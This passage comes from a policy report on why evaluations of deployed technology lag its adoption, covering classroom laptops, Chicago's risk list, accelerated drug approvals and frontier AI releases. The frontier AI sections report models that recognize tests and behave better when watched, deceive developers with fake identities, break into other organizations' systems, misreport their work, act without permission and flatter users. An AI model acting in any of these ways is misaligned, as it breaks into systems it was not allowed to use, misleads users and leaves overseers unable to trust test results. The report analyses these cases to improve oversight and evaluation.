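The laptops remained after the big purchases ended. The ministry planned to repair broken ones and replace 41,000 that had burned in a warehouse fire.

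In August 2020, the ministry announced that it would distribute 1,056,430 tablets to pupils and teachers, according to Andina's *Peru's Education Ministry*. It had just ordered the first 498,745, as Gadgerss' *Minedu anuncia la compra de un primer lote* (2020) reported. The laptop trial was a poor guide to this decision because it had compared laptops with ordinary lessons, and the pandemic had closed Peru's schools. Still, the ministry had reason to doubt that devices alone would help. The Inter-American Development Bank describes another experiment, in Lima from 2011 to 2013, in which pupils who received laptops, fast internet and a few hours of training learned no more than other pupils.

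### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police began using a computed list of people at high risk of shooting somebody or being shot. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the three RAND researchers who had evaluated crime forecasts in Shreveport, compared the 426 people on the pilot version of the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

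The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects, although its purpose was prevention. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the people on the list may also have been more dangerous in ways that police records didn't show.

The police department replied that it had improved the model since the pilot. That was a fair reason to question whether the pilot's estimate still applied, but the department had no comparable evidence that the new version worked better. The department went on to score nearly 400,000 people.

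The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. In an advisory published two months later, the city's inspector general called the scores unreliable, criticized officers' training and the access controls, and warned that people could face consequences for arrests that had never led to a conviction. The advisory came too late to have prompted the withdrawal, but the inquiry behind it may have contributed. Federal grants had paid for the program, and the inspector general found no long-term plan to sustain it. The 2016 evaluation may have damaged the list's reputation, but the police used later versions for three more years.

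### When good results led to expansion

Decision-makers do sometimes act on good results. Wisconsin's health system, for example, gave Abridge's AI scribe to many more clinicians after its own randomized trial. It had already connected the software to its records and trained people to use it, so expanding its use was relatively easy.

DellaVigna and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil, where researchers told some mayors about trials showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors became more likely to send the letters. The effect seems to have been larger in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though another explanation also fits the data. Only 24% of 41 innovations tested with grants from the US aid agency reached more than a million people.

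### Medicines sold before the final proof

In these cases, no law required anyone to finish an evaluation or act on it. US drug regulation has rules for both. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

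Drug companies usually finish the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval, but often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, trials were past their original completion date. Trials run late partly because patients have little incentive to join one, and perhaps receive a placebo, when their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

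*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46.

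At least nine drugs therefore won regular approval without proof of longer or better life, usually because they delayed the growth of the cancer. In total, at least 19 of the 39 decided cases lacked that proof, and ten of those, about half at most, were withdrawn. In the invented example earlier in this report, deploying everywhere while evaluating was better than waiting only if a failed tool had more than a 75% chance of being withdrawn. The comparison is rough, since a drug without proof of longer survival hasn't necessarily failed and patients with no other treatment have more to gain from early access. Still, even a regulator with the legal power to remove a product often leaves it on the market.

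Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on sale until 2023.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on their progress every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Starting the trial early addresses Buxton's problem because researchers can recruit patients before the drug is widely available.

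### Which evaluations caught up

The table covers the main attempts to measure a deployed tool's impact. It leaves out the audits of Epic, Optum and COMPAS, which measured accuracy or bias. Starting dates are approximate for tools that spread gradually.

| Deployment and study design | In use from | First result | Evidence lag | Tested version still in use? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
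| US classroom software (randomized) | By 2004 | 2007 | At least 3 years | Only partly | Congress had already cut the main subsidy |
| Peru's laptops (randomized) | 2008 | 2012 | 4 years | Yes | Mass laptop purchases stopped, perhaps for other reasons |
| Wisconsin's dropout score (natural experiment) | 2012 | 2023 | 11 years | Yes | No known change |
| Khanmigo (randomized) | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years | No | Khan Academy had already redesigned it |
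| Gemini in Sierra Leone (randomized) | 2025 | 2026 | 9 months | The lesson format, but not the first model | Not yet known |
| Federal subsidy for electronic records (natural experiment) | 2011 | 2014, for adoption only | No estimate for patients' health | Yes | No known change |
| Computerized ordering in Pittsburgh (before and after) | 2002 | 2005 | 3 years | Yes | A second hospital changed its plans |
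| First mammography software (non-randomized comparison) | 1998 | 2007 | 9 years | Yes | Use kept rising |
| AI mammography in Sweden (randomized) | During the trial, from 2021 | 2023 for detection, 2026 for interval cancers | 2 to 5 years | Probably updated | Some programs adopted AI before the 2026 result |
| San Diego's sepsis alert (before and after) | 2022 | 2024 | 1 year | Yes | No known change |
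| AI scribes (randomized) | By early 2025 | Late 2025 | Under 1 year | Probably, with updates | Wisconsin's health system expanded its use |
| AI Consult in Kenya (randomized) | 2024 | 2026 | 2.5 years | Not known | Plans for other countries were already under way |
| Virginia's sentencing score (difference-in-differences) | 2002 | 2019 | 17 years | Revised, with similar effects | No known change |
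| Mecklenburg County's reforms (before and after) | 2014 | 2019 | 5 years | Yes | No known change |
| Dane County's risk score (randomized) | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years | Yes | The county kept it |
| Iowa's risk score (randomized) | 2018 | Unfinished | None | No | The state ended the pilot without results |
| Chicago's list (matched comparison) | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years | No | Police expanded it, then dropped it in 2019 |

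Randomized trials have the best record of producing useful estimates while there is still a decision to make. Trials of Peru's laptops, Dane County's score, AI scribes and Swedish mammography all did so. In each case, researchers assigned the tool at random before everyone had it, they could measure the main outcomes within about two years, and the tool stayed similar enough for the results to apply. The Khanmigo trial was as rigorous, but the tool changed too much for the results to apply. The Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

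Before-and-after studies were often quick, but they worked better as warnings, as in Pittsburgh, than as proof of benefit. Natural experiments tended to be slow, so their results remained useful only where the tool hardly changed, as in Virginia.

Evidence was more likely to influence a decision that somebody had to make anyway. The second children's hospital hadn't yet installed its ordering system, and Wisconsin's health system had to choose whether to pay for more scribes. Dane County and the American clinics with the first mammography software didn't have to decide anything to keep their tools, and the tools stayed in use. An institution could set an end date when it adopts a tool, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

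## The evidence behind frontier AI releases

Dane County could keep using its risk score without making a new decision, but companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, must decide whether to release each new model. They therefore have many chances to take evidence into account. But on release day, nearly all a company knows about a model is how it performs in tests, and evidence of its effect on people comes later, if anyone collects it.

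### What companies test before release

Capability benchmarks are sets of tasks with known answers or an automatic way to check the result. They provide accuracy evidence, but they don't show how well people will do when using the models. In the British trial of medical chatbots, the models did very well alone and the people using them did not. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

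Companies also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They compare the results with thresholds set in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

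Some tests of a model's dangerous abilities are randomized trials. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task, some with the model and some with only ordinary sources. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because uplift trials in that field gave concerning results. These trials are the closest thing to impact evidence before a release, though they measure how well volunteers do in an exercise, not whether anyone is harmed. Companies rarely run an equivalent trial of a model's benefits before selling it.

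Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Testers give the model simulated jobs where it could, for example, hide a mistake or use a password without permission, and count how often it does.

A company usually publishes the results of these tests in a system card, a long document released with the model. It describes the tests, scores and safeguards, and sometimes includes the findings of outside testers. System cards report more unfavorable results than most vendors' brochures do. But the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card, and companies follow no common standard that would make their cards comparable.

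| Kind of evidence | Usually available before release | Usually available only after release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Benchmark scores | Accuracy on the tasks that users bring |
| Safety tests | Tests for dangerous abilities; alignment tests in simulated jobs | Further tests by outsiders |
| Randomized trials | Small uplift trials of dangerous tasks; short tests of whether users like the model | Effects on work, learning, health or loneliness |
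| Staged rollouts | None | Possible, but companies seldom plan a comparison group |
| Monitoring | Records of the company's own tests and internal use | Incidents, complaints and misuse |

### When a model recognizes a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

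Test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 test scenarios. By a rule of thumb, the true failure rate after n tests without a failure could still be as high as 3/n, so the model may misbehave in up to 0.1% of ordinary tasks. Now suppose it recognizes 90% of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1%. Testers can't make this correction reliably because they don't know exactly which scenarios the model recognized.

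A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one, because a model that misbehaves even then may well misbehave in real use. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The AI Security Institute faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and attacked open-source projects, but it often seemed to know that the setting was simulated. The institute's Robert Kirk, quoted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), still found the behavior concerning because the model was unsure of this and also attacked targets it had described as real.

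A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

One of these incidents, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026. Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set in which the model had internet access. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A company can therefore have evidence about a model in its own files for months after the model goes on sale without noticing it.

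### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards. A system card covers one release, while in a risk report the company argues that its models as a whole are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all their behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

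METR reviewed that argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

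A developer can reasonably argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, but this offers little reassurance about a more capable successor. The developer has to make the argument again for each release, and it gets harder each time. Good evidence on safeguards or alignment might carry over to the next model, at least in part.

In an earlier review, the evidence arrived after the release. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

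By May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but the evidence it first gave didn't establish it.

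In all these reviews, Anthropic held most of the evidence. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR wrote, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect information that could help other AI developers.

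Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions, but not most of the grounds for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, though those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Outside evaluators' access is improving. Akinai Kanehiro (2026, in Japanese) reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic has no right to veto publication of their risk analysis.

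### The launch that OpenAI stopped

Evidence gathered before a release can stop it. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the new model had done badly in alignment tests.

According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

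These tests suited the decision well. OpenAI only needed to know whether the new model was less trustworthy than its predecessor, not how it would affect millions of people, and the predecessor's results provided a direct comparison. The result was also bad, and it is harder to dismiss because a model that recognizes a test may behave better on it.

OpenAI ran the tests, held the results and seems to have decided alone not to sell the model. It had commercial reasons to go ahead, since its developer conference was a day away and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives the company credit for holding back, but argues that a private firm shouldn't be the one deciding. Jackson also thinks it unlikely that OpenAI was seeking publicity when it called the model too dangerous to sell, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

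This is a counterexample to the idea that sponsors ignore bad results, but it came when acting on one was easiest, because nobody had to give up a model they were using. Outsiders also can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard is. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's fake identities and attacks. That model had been on sale for weeks and had misbehaved at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models.

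The decision only delayed the product line. OpenAI said it would keep working from the same base model, and in November it announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What happened to programmers' work

Programmers were among the first to use frontier models heavily at work, so there is more evidence about them than about most users. The best-known trial, now dated, began in early 2025, when METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks that the programmers needed to do anyway, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. That July, it reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

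The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with old models and people working on code they already knew very well, so it can't be used to judge current tools. The mistaken belief is more worrying, because employers often decide whether a tool works by asking the people who use it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, estimated that programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

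METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving. This is an example of Buxton's law, which plays out faster in software than in surgery. The tools in the first trial improved too quickly for its result to last, and by the time of the second, the people who benefited most were no longer willing to be in the comparison group.

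Researchers can instead study whole companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) covered 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per programmer, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

That result is more encouraging than the 2025 trial's, but pull requests are a weak measure of output, because a programmer with a target can split one change into two. The order to produce more may also have had an effect apart from the AI. The share of changes reverted is some evidence that quality held up, though it misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain. If that share stayed the same while the total doubled, the firm was reverting about twice as many changes as before.

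Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published in September 2026. On those figures, each release came with about twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads didn't rise to match either.

Some of the extra activity may pay off later, since a project can improve for months before its next release. People also still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and faster coding doesn't shorten those steps. The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues counted changes, which are close to what AI directly produces, and the effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to something a customer would notice. A company that tracks only the amount of code could conclude that AI had nearly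 tripled its output.

### A fault that user tests missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them, agreed with almost anything and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the update looked good in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in A/B tests. In the A/B tests, a small share of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and decided to trust the positive signals from users.

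An A/B test is a randomized trial, so the problem was the outcome it measured rather than its design. The test measured whether people liked the answers in the short run, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The training and the test therefore both used user approval, which can reward flattery.

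The fault became public quickly because the compliments were plainly absurd and anybody could post a screenshot of one. This fits Gans's argument that wide use reveals harm. OpenAI could also reverse the update easily because the previous version was still available. Wide use reveals much less about a harm that builds up over months and looks like ordinary unhappiness.

### Chatbots and loneliness

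Loneliness is one such harm. Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran the most informative trial of how chatbots affect it, published in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use a text chatbot or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they chose.

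People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. Talking to the chatbot by voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

The result that attracts the most attention is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialized less. The researchers didn't randomize how much people used it, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. Everybody in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can compare types of use but can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would be without one.

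Guingrich and Graziano's 2025 paper, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a comparison group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games, and found no significant effect on people's social lives. By Lehr's rule, a trial of that size can detect an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one that would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

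These results came out more than two years after ChatGPT was released. They are still useful because current chatbots also talk with people about their feelings, but a newer model with a different personality may not have the same effect.

### New models every few weeks

On November 18, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, described this acceleration in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models a few weeks later.

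The table shows how many models a company would release during various studies if it kept up Google's pace. It leaves out the time researchers need to recruit participants and analyze results.

| Study | Period of use that it covered | Releases in that time at Google's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and loneliness (Fang and colleagues) | 4 weeks | 2 |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone's schools | 8 weeks | 4 or 5 |
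| Programmers' speed (METR's first trial) | About 20 weeks | 11 |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Two school years | About 50 |

No company is likely to keep up that pace for two years, and a new model doesn't always replace an old one. Still, even a four-week trial now takes longer than the average gap between Google's releases, so researchers can't estimate each model's impact before the next arrives, however well they plan.

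As with the tutoring trials, an estimate can outlast the model it was based on if the benefit comes mostly from how people use the model. For example, if faster coding leads to few extra releases because people still have to review the code, that finding probably applies to the next model too, until AI takes over the reviewing. But a company can quickly change how much its model flatters users, so a finding about one model's flattery doesn't carry over to the next.

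### Why staged access reveals little

Companies could learn more from the way they already release models. Google first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. On October 28, 2026, when most people still couldn't use it, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its overall index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The release resembled an experiment, because for a few weeks some users had the top model on that index and others did not.

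Comparing companies that got early access to frontier AI with those that didn't wasn't a fair test, because the two groups differed from the start. Companies that get early access tend to be larger or keener, or to have staff ready to try new tools. They might have improved faster even without the AI, as might keen hospitals that go first in a rollout.

A developer could turn staged access into a staged rollout with little more than a lottery. If 800 companies applied and there was room for 400, the developer could draw lots and ask both groups to report the same outcomes. By Lehr's rule, groups of that size are large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The waiting companies would probably use a rival's model, so the trial would measure the new model's advantage over the best alternative, which is what a buyer wants to know.

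The comparison would end at general release, perhaps only weeks later. That is long enough to measure how much work people finish, but not whether they lose skills or come to depend on the model. To study those effects, a developer would have to keep some applicants waiting for months while its competitors offered them something nearly as good.

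## What the record predicts for frontier AI deployment

Schools, hospitals and courts usually adopted a tool before anyone had measured its impact, and they rarely gave it up when the results disappointed. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the five predictions below should hold through the end of 2028. The probabilities are rough judgments based on fewer than twenty deployments, which aren't a random sample because researchers chose the ones they thought worth studying.

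| Prediction | Basis | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most randomized trials of frontier models' impact will report on a model that its developer has already replaced | The median medical trial tested a 21-month-old model | 95% | A broad review finds that most trials published in 2028 tested the developer's current model |
| Developers will release models on the strength of capability and safety tests, without an estimate of impact | Only 7% of popular school software has a good comparison behind it; hospitals mostly check accuracy | 90% | At least half of the leading developers' releases in 2028 come with a randomized estimate of the effect on work, learning or health |
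| Average effects in ordinary use will be smaller than in closely supervised trials | Khan Academy did far better with supervision in India than in Tennessee's ordinary classes | 75% | Where researchers have measured both, the effect in ordinary use is usually at least as large |
| Developers will finish many required safety studies late, unless lateness can cost them permission to sell | About a third of unfinished confirmatory drug trials were past their original dates | 75% | Developers finish nine in ten such studies on time without that threat |
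| Buyers will seldom drop a tool because a trial found no benefit | Dane County kept its risk score; American clinics kept the first mammography software | 85% | More than a quarter of buyers stop using a tool within a year of such a result |

If the predictions were independent, the chance that all five come true would be about 41%, so at least one would probably fail. But they all rest on the assumption that nobody will require developers or buyers to produce evidence of impact, so a law requiring it could overturn several of them at once.

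The prediction about ordinary use is partly arithmetic. Suppose an AI scribe saves doctors 20 minutes a day if they use it for every note. Doctors who use it for 71% of their notes, as in Wisconsin's trial, would save about 14 minutes, while those who use an equally good tool for a third of their visits, as at UCLA, would save less than seven. Volunteers and supervised pupils tend to use a product more than people who are just given a login. The probability is only 75% because models can improve a lot between a trial and a wide release, and because some carry out long tasks by themselves, so the benefit depends less on how diligent the user is.

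Developers have sometimes acted quickly on signs of danger, but a trial that finds no benefit gives neither the developer nor the buyer an urgent reason to act. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, and it never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although one day's trading is weak evidence about the financial effect of caution. None of these decisions followed a trial showing that a model did not benefit its users.

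### Why frontier AI may do better

Unlike a school district or county court, developers of hosted models, which run on the company's own computers, can see at once how much people use a new feature and can randomly assign which users get it. Detecting a doubling of an injury that affects one in 10,000 people requires a trial of 480,000 people. A company with 100 million users could run that trial on fewer than one in 200 of them.

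A trial of a chatbot would have to find out who was harmed. A developer's records show what people typed and whether they came back, but not whether they passed an exam or recovered from an illness. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had plenty of users but measured the wrong outcome. And because anyone can open a rival's chatbot, a trial can compare two versions much more easily than it can compare access to AI with no access.

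A developer can replace a hosted model within hours, which strengthens Gans's case for learning through use. But withdrawing a model doesn't reverse everything it changed. Pupils who stopped writing their own essays may not start again, and a company that has reorganized its work around a model will probably switch to another model rather than return to its old way of working.

The developer has all these advantages, but it is also the sponsor with the most to lose from a bad result. When trials are cheap, it can no longer use cost as an excuse for not running them, but it still has the incentive that Pritchett described.

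### Why frontier AI may do worse

A mammography program has one purpose, so researchers can choose a main outcome and wait for it. People use a frontier model for schoolwork, medical questions, programming, companionship and much else, and researchers can learn little about the other uses from a trial of one. Testing 50 uses with 800 people each would take 40,000 people for every new model. At the usual threshold for significance, about one in 40 uses with no benefit would appear helpful by chance.

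Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall those copies, so even if the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates worry about downloadable systems partly because users can customize them in ways that leave few guardrails.

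Trials can't measure the risk of a catastrophe, because even one would be too many. A history without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings, but nine safe flights could only rule out a failure rate above about 28% with 95% confidence.

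By the same calculation, 50 model releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 6% per release, and only if later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones. That assumption also matters to the case for gradual adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the danger as a fixed fact about a technology, which society gradually learns, so each year without a disaster is reassuring. If every new generation of models can bring a new danger, a safe year with the old generation is less reassuring than their analysis implies.

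The record of technology deployments in schools, hospitals and courts should be a fairly good guide to frontier AI's effects on learning, health and work, where the buyers are often the same institutions. It is less useful for predicting the effects of a model that helps to build its own successor, because it contains no comparable case.

### The evidence dilemma

A government that regulates AI early may impose rules that are useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

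In the cases from schools, hospitals and courts, governments could influence how soon evidence arrived, which makes the dilemma less sharp. Researchers could have compared pupils on either side of the cutoff in Wisconsin's dropout score years earlier than they did, and drug companies produced evidence of effectiveness once the law required it.

Casper and colleagues think that demanding evidence can prevent people from gathering it. If lawmakers refuse to require transparency until someone proves there is a problem, outsiders may never get the information they need to prove it. Their main example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

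They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers study what they can measure, which favors obvious faults over slow social effects, and many work for AI companies or are funded by them. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The historical comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one does. Casper and colleagues most strongly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, five of whom had industry ties that the article should have disclosed but didn't. But the passage they quote would require strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and a duty to report incidents is not very committal. The two groups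 disagree less about reporting rules than about stronger measures, such as blocking a release.

Some policy researchers would use regulation to produce the missing evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, make developers disclose more to the public, collect reports of harm, and protect independent researchers from being banned or sued when they look for faults in a model. Casper and colleagues, who want something similar, list 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more.

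This approach eases the dilemma, because a government can require evidence without first deciding how dangerous the technology is. Most of the proposals would provide better information about models and accidents, but few would produce a comparison group.

Lawmakers who want proof of harm before they restrict a product seldom ask for proof of benefit before a public school buys it. Applying the same standard to both decisions would slow some purchases as well as some regulations.

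In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Much of the record supports the view that institutions set the pace at which technology changes work. Electronic records reached most hospitals long before hospitals had changed how they worked, and AI has increased coding activity much more than it has increased software releases. If institutions do set the pace, evaluators have more time than the schedule of model releases suggests, because a finding about how teachers or doctors work with AI may still hold after several new models have come out.

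However, institutions can install AI quickly. One health system gave AI scribes to more than 2,400 clinicians in a day. Even if a tool's effects appear slowly, a hospital may not have time to evaluate it, because the hospital can become dependent on the tool before benefiting from it.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI won't quickly cure most diseases, because clinical trials take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. They think the debate is missing the next question, which is whether testing could be faster. The same question applies to testing AI. Schools and clinics could agree in advance to take part in a series of trials, decide once which outcomes to measure, and randomly assign access to each important new model as it arrives. That would save months of recruitment for each trial, but outcomes such as graduation would still take just as long to observe.

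### What current rules require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits serious risks. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, which include grading pupils and assisting judges, but an amendment has postponed those duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

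| Rule | Main requirements | Would it produce impact evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | No, though auditors could check a developer's claims about safety |
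| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Checks on accuracy, human oversight, and monitoring after sale | Only if someone adds a comparison group |

None of these rules requires a developer to find out whether its product makes people better off. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which no trial could measure, but it leaves the evaluation of ordinary effects on learning or health to the same buyers and vendors who have neglected it for decades.

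A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's systems, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference until then.

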